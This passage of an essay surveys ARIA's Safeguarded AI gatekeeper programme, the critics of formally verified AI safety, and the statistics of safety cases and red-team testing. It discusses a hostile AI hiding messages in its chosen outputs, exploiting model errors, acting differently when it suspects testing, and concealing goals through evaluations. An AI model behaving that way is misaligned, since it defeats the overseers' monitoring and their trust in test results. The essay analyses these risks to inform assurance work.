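The main attempt to build this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed it and was its first director. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and let it operate only within agreed limits. The most capable AI models available would help write the world models and search for the proofs, and a checker that had itself been proved correct would confirm the results. By its end, the programme was to show that AI could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, with a quantitative safety guarantee.

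Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each meant to answer a common doubt:

- Many people doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. One area would build tools with which experts in power grids or epidemics could write models and specifications without being mathematicians.
- Others think that an AI which provably meets its specification could never compete with ordinary AI. The machine-learning area would train a controller for a complex simulated system that had verified bounds on its risk and still performed better than controllers without them.
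- Sceptics also expect that nobody would use such a system. The applications area would get an organisation to run one in its actual operations.

Dalrymple's political goal beyond these demonstrations was to convince governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period was over. In his simplified game-theoretic model, the parties could rationally agree to this if it took less than 15 years and produced more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He estimated that people in 2024 generally expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. These figures are rough guesses, but they show how much the plan depended on persuading people.

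### The change of course

In 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant to carry out the entire machine-learning area, with a deadline of 1 October, but it never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would "come online soon by default", so a special team to develop them seemed much less valuable. He also now thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. When a colleague suggested stopping the selection at once, he quickly agreed.

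The money went to the tools. Dalrymple wanted a broader toolkit that AI companies could also use to train their models, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. He suggested demonstrating it with a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment now often communicates over the internet instead of over dedicated wires.

ARIA then dropped the second round of its applications area, for which ARIA (2024) had planned £8.4 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives a different reason. The round was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service, but progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through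 it, and anyone can run an openly available model without one. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has the same weakness as long as ordinary chips run unproved programs.

Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, succeeded him as director. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she confirms that the £18 million went to tools and writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents verify important software and infrastructure.

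It starts with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and an encouraging precedent in HACMS, the American programme that used verified software to protect a helicopter. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams must state what kind of attacker their proofs assume, and ARIA will have a separate group attack each verified system. This is sensible because bugs often turn up just outside the proved part of a system.

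In August 2026, ARIA also moved the field that Dalrymple had outlined in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) into a wider one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. This did not change any active funding.

### Did the gatekeeper fail?

The change of course is weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper can work, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before anyone had carried it out, so no team had tried and failed to train a controller with verified bounds on its risk. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the chances of an international agreement, and says its conviction in the vision is unchanged. An agency would probably say that in any case, but ARIA's account is plausible. Google DeepMind's four-week proof about Signal supports Dalrymple's prediction that AI would soon be good at proofs without ARIA's help.

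But the prediction covers only part of the original plan. Signal's proof concerns software, so it didn't need a model of pumps, weather or customers. AI that is good at proofs makes verification easier, but it doesn't show that a world model is accurate or that a controller with a guarantee can compete with one without. ARIA's early application projects made some progress on modelling. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is still far from having an AI run a supply chain with a proved bound on the risk.

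The political plan has fared worse than the technical one. It required the leading developers to keep their most powerful systems behind gatekeepers, and Ammann, who has strong reason to want this, now considers a timely consensus less likely. The programme's choice of cybersecurity suggests that the people running it expect proofs to become useful sooner for software than for physical systems.

Ammann's thesis still includes those systems among the applications to attempt as the tools improve. Each would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, with a certificate covering all three. She also asks whether AI models will remain steerable enough through 2030 to be useful for this work. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves about a year for a first demonstration.

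## Can the physical world and harm be modelled well enough for such a bound?

A gatekeeper's guarantees depend on its world model and its specification, and two critics doubt that anyone can write these well enough for the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argued this in a long 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued it more briefly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests software on randomly generated inputs. He joined the AI company Anthropic but gave the talk in a personal capacity. Both critics like formal verification but object to what its advocates promise for AI.

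Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson directly. Ammann and Omohundro had both worked on the original proposal with Dalrymple and colleagues.

### The Mars lander

Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check that the logic of its landing system would work as designed for every permitted input. Dickson points out that the proof didn't cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would raise the number of successes in 100 missions from 50 to 60.

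To extend the proof to the landing, engineers would need limits on the wind, the density of the air, the strength of the parachute and the roughness of the ground, with good reasons to believe each one. Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter.

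Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI at least makes them explicit so that people can check them. This is an advantage, since an engineer can dispute an assumed limit on wind speed only if someone has stated it. But it doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because the stated assumptions can still be false.

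### True without being exact

Ammann's main answer is that a model can be true without being exact. She wants the world model to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that could happen and possibly some that couldn't. Her example is a model that specifies only that a temperature will be less than 50 degrees.

Suppose this model describes a pump motor at the waterworks whose real temperature varies between 31 and 44 degrees over a day. The model is true of every reading without predicting any of them. If the motor is safe below 80 degrees, the model is enough to prove it safe. If the motor has to stay below 45 degrees, the proof fails, even though the real motor never gets that hot. If the motor later reaches 52 degrees, the model was unsound, and nobody can rely on proofs that used it.

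Probabilities can be inexact too. Suppose the company's records show only that each of two pumps has a 1 to 5 per cent chance of failing this month. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If the company can't rule out a common cause, such as a power cut, the chance could be as high as 5 per cent, 20 times higher.

A good model can also leave out most of the physics. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the ball hitting the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers represented with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but she acknowledges that nobody had certified how far the springs could differ from real rubber. A proof would need that limit, and finding it may take more work than building the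 simulation.

### Measuring the starting point

Even with a perfect model, a verifier needs to know the starting state of whatever is being modelled. Dickson thinks getting this data is often the most expensive part of modelling. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes, and one of the scientists didn't expect a complete map for decades.

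Ammann replies that complete data is needed only for exact predictions. To prove that a quantity stays below a limit, it is often enough to know roughly where it starts. Suppose the chlorine in a reservoir is between 1.8 and 2.2 milligrams per litre, the dosing pump can add at most 1 milligram per litre in an hour, and nothing else raises the level. After an hour the level is at most 3.2, which is below the limit of 4. After two hours without a new measurement it could be 4.2, so the proof fails. The company can solve this by measuring every hour.

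The uncertainty in that example grows by a fixed amount each hour, but in a chaotic system it multiplies. If an error of 0.001 doubles every hour, it exceeds 1 after ten hours, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten more hours. So Dickson's objection is weak for reservoirs but strong for systems where small differences grow quickly. Ammann herself excludes domains dominated by chaos, along with problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

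### Laws of physics and rules for bridges

Dickson also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which anyone could derive a proof. Omohundro disagrees about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known fundamental laws cover everything in ordinary human experience. Omohundro adds that engineers have precise models of fluids, metals and circuits.

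He also points out that a proof doesn't have to simulate every step. If someone pulls a weight on an ideal spring 10 centimetres from its resting position and lets go, conservation of energy guarantees that it will never move farther than that from the resting position, however long it bounces. Another commenter doubted that such shortcuts exist for brains or large neural networks.

Even if the fundamental laws of physics are complete, they help a verifier less than Omohundro suggests. Another critic in the same discussion observed that nobody could use those laws alone to work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers choose their approximations case by case and check them against experiments, so a sound model needs a limit on the error of each approximation. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) list a formal model of mechanical engineering as a future project, because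 many of the field's practices have no formal version.

Omohundro's best evidence is the roughly five million bridges in daily use, which engineers build from rules and tables and which rarely fall down. A commenter replied that these rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build one that did. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He concluded that designers need proofs against every attack in a specified class.

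A gatekeeper is supposed to work even if the AI behind it is hostile. Suppose the company's model is wrong about one pumping schedule in a million. An ordinary engineer would probably never propose that schedule, but an AI that wanted to cause damage could search for it. So a model that has worked well for years with human designers may be much less reliable when an AI chooses the designs.

### Screening DNA orders

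Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would require a proof of safety for machines that make DNA to order. The two sides have argued about this example more than any other, partly because they have different proofs in mind.

Dickson assumes the proof would have to show that a sequence is harmless to people. He thinks that for a new virus, this would mean simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson doesn't expect a risk bound to make this much easier, because even a weak bound would need nearly as detailed a model, and a 1 per cent chance of making a deadly virus would still be far too high.

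Ammann proposes an easier question: whether a virus can enter human cells, which it must do to infect someone. A verifier could pair each protein that the virus's DNA codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the two could let the virus in. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. If a virus had 10 proteins and the cells had 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, and each check would involve only a tiny patch of membrane.

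This check is a sound overapproximation applied to biology, and like the 50-degree model it rejects some safe cases. It would block some gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells. Ammann would block fewer safe sequences by collecting antibodies that neutralise the suspicious proteins and rejecting only the sequences for which no antibody works. She accepts that all of this is beyond current abilities.

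Her proposal makes the problem much smaller, but it isn't yet a proof. The verifier needs a guaranteed limit on the error for every pair of proteins, so a program that usually predicts correctly whether two proteins interact isn't enough. Several proteins may also act together in ways that checking pairs would miss. And some DNA can do harm without a virus that enters cells by itself, such as a gene for a toxin or, as Dickson mentions, a sequence that someone inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

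In a comment under Ammann's article, Omohundro describes a simpler proof. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else, even if an AI tries to subvert it. He writes that he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. This proof is far more realistic because the theorem doesn't involve biology. It also guarantees less than their 2023 paper described, where the software that designs new molecules had to prove them safe for people.

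The list moves the hard judgement from the verifier to the board. There are about 10^120 possible sequences of 200 DNA letters, so nearly every new sequence a researcher wants will be missing from the list until someone approves it. The board also has to consider whether a customer could join several approved sequences into a dangerous one.

A buyer would still have to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks this would take intensive and continuous inspections. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would reduce the need for inspections, but the hardware would then also have to be trusted.

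### Writing down harm

Dickson doubts that anyone could write the specification for a chatbot. A ban on misinformation, for example, would be hard to specify because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and the developer can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes, objects more generally that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a proof would require a perfect account of everything the designers don't know.

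The difficulty already arises with ordinary software. A commenter on Dickson's essay was optimistic about proving that a program does what its owner wants, even under attack. Proving that it never harms anything else is much harder. The program might send a series of innocent-looking requests to somebody's database and trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including each system's undiscovered bugs.

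Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can list the states a particular system must avoid, or require only that a simpler backup controller can always bring the system back to safety. Narrow AI systems could also look for mistakes in the specification by suggesting surprising ways to satisfy it. At the waterworks, such a system might suggest adding no chlorine, which would keep the level below 4 milligrams per litre. The company would then add a minimum level, because untreated water can spread disease.

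This works well when a few physical quantities are good indicators of harm and experts already know the limits. It works less well in a biology laboratory. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's article, Hatfield-Dodds challenges readers to write a specification that blocks unsafe outcomes there without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to alter wild populations and prevent pandemics. An experiment can be valuable or dangerous depending on who does it and why, which is hard to capture in a list of forbidden states.

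### Whether AI will help in time

Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models and specifications. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so he doubted that adding AI systems of roughly human ability would change much. He thought AI would help substantially only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late.

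Ammann expected help much sooner, from assistants that draft parts of a model, suggest corrections and look for counterexamples, much as AI already helped programmers. She saw no reason such assistants would have to be superintelligent.

Progress since then supports her on timing. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems within about two years. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal suggests that this forecast was roughly right. The AI agents in that project also did some modelling when they defined the processor's instructions.

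But processors are designed to follow rules and come with manuals, whereas nobody has a manual for a human cell or the corroded pipes under a city. AI can read the scientific literature and propose models faster than people can, but someone still has to run the experiments and inspect the pipes. Dickson was probably too pessimistic about how soon AI would be useful, but right about which part of the work would be hardest.

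Ammann also doesn't want AI to write the models alone, because a mistaken or hostile AI could leave out the accident that matters. She wants human experts to be able to audit everything. As models get longer, auditing them may take longer than writing them.

### When a model allows too much

In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He objects that in a complicated environment, any model loose enough to be true will be too loose to prove anything people want to know. Anyone can make a model sound by loosening its bounds. For example, a model that says a pump motor will stay below 5,000 degrees is almost certainly true, but it can't show that the motor will stay below 80.

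This could happen with a general assistant. Suppose the world model allows every possible human reaction to a message. Some conceivable reader might respond to almost any message by hurting someone, so the verifier would have to reject nearly everything the assistant writes. It could approve more only if the model excluded some reactions, and nobody knows which reactions are impossible. The waterworks company, by contrast, can let residents open their taps in any pattern because the width of the pipes limits how much water they can draw. No comparable physical limit applies to what people may do after reading a message.

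Ammann had written that Guaranteed Safe AI would address systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (writing programs automatically from specifications), asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every way people could behave.

As a partial answer, her article suggests limiting how much the AI can communicate. If the AI has to prove that its solution is the only acceptable one, it can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 pumping schedules are acceptable, choosing one can convey 10 bits, and choosing one every hour for a day can convey 240, enough for a hidden message of 30 characters. A chatbot's answer of 100 tokens can convey about 1,560 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. As a reader of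 the article noted, nobody knows how many bits are safe. The method could suit a machine that returns schedules or proofs, but it would remove most of what makes a chatbot useful.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that runtime monitoring, which he supports, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is unfair, because the guarantee holds relative to a model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits the world. But he has a point about the name, since most people who hear "guaranteed safe" won't expect the guarantee to lapse when the model stops fitting.

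### Power grids and chatbots

Neither side expects a proof that a chatbot is safe. Ammann thinks the approach best suits areas with solid science, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Both Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds would use formal tools to supplement current safety methods. But Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe the core claims of Guaranteed Safe AI, and he made no exception for closed domains when he dismissed sound overapproximations.

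A power grid controller is a good candidate for such a bound because it receives measurements and sends commands of known kinds, engineers know the equations for current and voltage, and the equipment has rated limits. The model still has to allow for storms, broken sensors and attackers. A general assistant is harder to model because it can receive any text and affect anyone who reads its answer. Many systems fall between the two. A controller that also sends written instructions to repair crews, for example, needs a proof about its electrical commands and some other safeguard for its messages.

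They also disagree about how much closed domains matter. In a comment listed among *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the urgent dangers of general AI when asked why it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up, and that verified software, power grids and water supplies would leave a hostile AI fewer ways to do damage. This is a good argument for protecting infrastructure, but it doesn't show how to make general assistants safe, and companies are already selling them. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover, and Ammann's article gives no figure.

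A bet may settle a small part of the dispute. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper that the project would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and built at least three copies by the end of 2026. If the locks exist by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Although a lock is about as closed as a physical system can be, people discussing the bet immediately asked what should count as picking it.

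## How small a risk can be shown without a proof?

Nobody has proved that airliners or nuclear power stations are safe. Engineers rely instead on safety margins, the gap between the failure rate they expect and the rate they can tolerate. Even Ammann doesn't think proofs are promising for chatbots, so a margin may be the best assurance available for the AI systems most people use.

### A tolerated rate and an estimate

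The best-known target is in civil aviation, where aircraft makers must keep "catastrophic failure conditions" below one in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, if 1,000 aircraft with one critical system each fly for 30 years, there is still about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in the fleet, and every aircraft has many critical systems.

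Engineers estimate the actual rate with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safeguards that should stop it, and multiply the probabilities along each path. They then add the results to estimate the risk.

Suppose the dosing valve at the waterworks sticks open about once in ten years. The extra chlorine reaches the taps only if the sensor misses it, which happens one time in 100, and the emergency shut-off also fails, which again happens one time in 100. The estimate is then

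`1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10⁵ per year`

or one incident in 100,000 years. The city tolerates one in 10,000 years, so the margin is a factor of ten.

This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If a shared power supply could disable both, the risk could be as high as one incident in 1,000 years, ten times what the city tolerates. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that safeguards that share code, data or suppliers tend to fail together. It says a company should provide evidence of independence before relying on it.

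### Safety cases

An estimate like this is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI.

The main claim for the waterworks might be that the AI is safe enough to run the city's supply for the next year. Several narrower claims would support it, such as the claims that the shut-off works and that the engineers have found all the likely causes of an overdose. Each of these narrower claims needs its own evidence, such as maintenance records, test results or expert judgement.

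*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers how to work out confidence in a main claim from confidence in the claims that support it. If the main claim depends on five narrower claims and the company is 95 per cent sure of each, its doubt about the main claim may be as high as 25 per cent.

This matters most when the estimated risk is very small. Suppose the safety case arrives at one incident in 100,000 years, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, and in that case the true rate is one in 100 years. The overall risk per year is

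`0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1/9,100`

which is above the city's limit. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so adding a third safeguard to the calculation would hardly reduce it. The company would do better to have outsiders look for the mistake.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the method used in nuclear power and aerospace to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm, place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, and record their assumptions. This is useful discipline, but the numbers are much harder to obtain than for a part such as a valve, because manufacturers keep records of valve failures and nobody has a record of how often language models help people cause an epidemic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)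 lists, among other unsolved problems, how to find risks that have no historical precedent and how to judge safeguards that have not been in use for long.

AI companies therefore mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how often it may cause harm. They also consider marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to what people could do without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the developer's threat scenarios.

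*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes thresholds for several kinds of danger, including models that deceive their evaluators. It sets them conservatively because reliable estimates of the risk don't exist. Crossing some of the thresholds would lead to stronger safeguards instead of an immediate halt.

A cautious capability threshold can be a good rule. If experts try hard and still can't get useful help with a weapon from a model, the company may not need to know how many people would ask for it. Once the model can give that help, though, the threshold gives no information about the probability of harm, and the company has to show that its safeguards work.

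### When nothing has gone wrong

The simplest evidence that a safeguard works is a long run without failures. Suppose a system has come through n independent trials without failing. If its true probability of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate.

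After 1,000 days without a chlorine incident, the company can claim that the chance of one is at most 0.3 per cent per day. That still allows about one incident a year. To show by experience alone that incidents happen no more than once in 10,000 years, the waterworks would have to run for 30,000 years without one. A hundred identical waterworks would each have to run for 300 years.

### Driverless cars

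*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this arithmetic to test drives of driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To demonstrate a rate no higher than this, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

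Measuring the death rate is much harder than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same fleet 400 years. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before companies offered them to the public.

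Ten years later there is far more evidence. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of 1,020. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over an earlier period, covering about 50 million driverless miles.

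The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't show that the cars have met RAND's test, which requires a run with no deaths. Waymo's published figures count deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways and comes from cities with hardly any snow, while RAND's death rate covers all American driving. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

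The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injury crashes are common. Human drivers have nearly four per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, so a large difference shows up quickly.

Waymo gathered these data after it had released the cars. It uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a new version of its software is safe enough, and the crash data then show whether that judgement was sound. This order is reasonable for cars because a crash harms a few people and the company can correct the fault before many more crashes follow, but it would be a poor way to learn about a failure that could kill millions at once.

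### One in a billion hours

Aviation's target is much harder to demonstrate than a limit on road deaths. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would fail once in 10 billion hours. Testers would have to wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single computer, or 114 years with 10,000 of them, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

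Testers usually fix each fault they find. But the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and those that rarely cause failures take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment with one program and estimated that finding its 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

The difficulty depends on how often the system acts. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, while the AI that plans the waterworks' hourly schedules might make only one decision an hour. If testing each decision took a tenth of a second, then by the same formula the hourly system would need about 32 years of testing to reach the same target. A thousand computers working in parallel could finish in under two weeks. The company would still need 10 billion realistic test situations and a dependable way to judge 10 billion answers.

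Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of

`t₀ / (t₀ + t)`

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing.

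A tester with good reasons to trust the program from the start would need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini looked for reasons strong enough to close the gap but found none. A development team's good record helps only a little. If ten out of ten earlier projects met the target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. Having separate teams write the same program also helps less than one might expect, because inputs that make one team's program fail tend to make the others fail too. Butler and Finelli likewise found no way to justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

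Safety margins are also harder to apply to software than elsewhere in engineering. A builder who is unsure about the traffic on a bridge can make it strong enough for twice the expected load. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20, so the extra strength protects against many mistakes in the builder's calculations. But a program may handle a huge input correctly and fail on a small one because of a single unusual digit. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a tester often can't say what would count as extra stress for a program, so passing a stress test is weak evidence that it will work under ordinary conditions.

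They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance about software for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem where proofs could yet do so. seL4 suggests that there are now a few, so a proof can sometimes give more assurance than testing can.

Aviation is therefore a less simple model for AI than people sometimes suggest. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its requirement of one failure in a billion hours excluded software faults, so the industry had no such number for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI system.

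### Why advanced AI is harder to assess than a car

Waymo's record is persuasive partly because driving next month will be much like driving last month. By contrast, people find new uses for a general AI system soon after its release, and developers keep changing the model and connecting it to new tools. *R-BED* treats evidence as valid only for the configuration, users and period it came from. It also counts undetected harms as unresolved, since victims may not report them or may not know that an AI was involved.

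Failures of AI systems also share causes. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes, all copies of a model have the same weights, so a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably work on the rest. Someone who discovers it can publish it the same day. Even if the company has seen millions of harmless conversations by then, the rule of three gives a misleadingly low limit on the failure rate because the trials aren't independent.

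The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models also often suspect they are being tested. Their good behaviour in tests may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

### What a clean test result is worth

Before release, AI companies test a model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a good result provides. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

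Whether this is reassuring depends on how rare the harm has to be. The table shows how likely a model with a given rate of harmful answers is to pass, assuming the prompts are independent.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of none in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring this chance down to about 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 per cent | 2,995 |
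| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 per cent | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 per cent | 299,572 |

Kaur uses figures like these to defend red-teaming as well as to criticise it. Existing tests are large enough to give real assurance about harms that would show up about once in 100 prompts. A model with that rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence that the rate is lower, and seeing none is stronger evidence.

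The tests are far too small to detect rare harms. A model that gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 prompts could still pass all 520 test prompts. If people sent it a million prompts of the same kind, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers. Small risks accumulate over many uses, as Yudkowsky has pointed out about AI that rewrites itself.

Kaur also proposes deriving the amount of testing from a regulator's priorities. Suppose a regulator considers it 100 times worse to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. A clean result then has to raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a rate of 1 in 100 and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 prompts. If "unsafe" means 1 in 10,000, it takes 92,097. With a limit of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't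 double the odds once the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim to know which catastrophic harms are that rare, but recommends that companies rely on other kinds of evidence for any that are.

Many prompts in real tests are variations on a few templates, so they give less information than the same number of independent prompts. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and answers within a group are only mildly correlated, they may give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what people type after release. When Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot requests, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the requests. But most of those requests were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

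Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful answer from 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable improve by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a rate of 1 in 1,000. But a company can use this reasoning only if it knows roughly how often the team succeeds with each kind of model. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate for unsafe models on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that companies often have such models but almost never publish the result.

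### Tests for hidden goals

No number of prompts can settle some questions about a model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and guidelines increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will stay under human control. They think behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within a limit. But a model that hides a goal throughout testing produces the same test results as a model without that goal.

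Kaur's arithmetic leads to the same result. If a model with a hidden goal and a model without one are both certain to pass, no number of passes changes the odds that the model being tested has a hidden goal. In practice, a model with a hidden goal may occasionally slip, and testers who catch a slip learn a great deal. But a clean record doesn't show whether a model has no hidden goal or hides it very well.

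One objection is that regulators accept statistical evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. This reply is only partly convincing for aircraft, because the software on board has no such physical limits, as Littlewood and Strigini showed. But flight software at least behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

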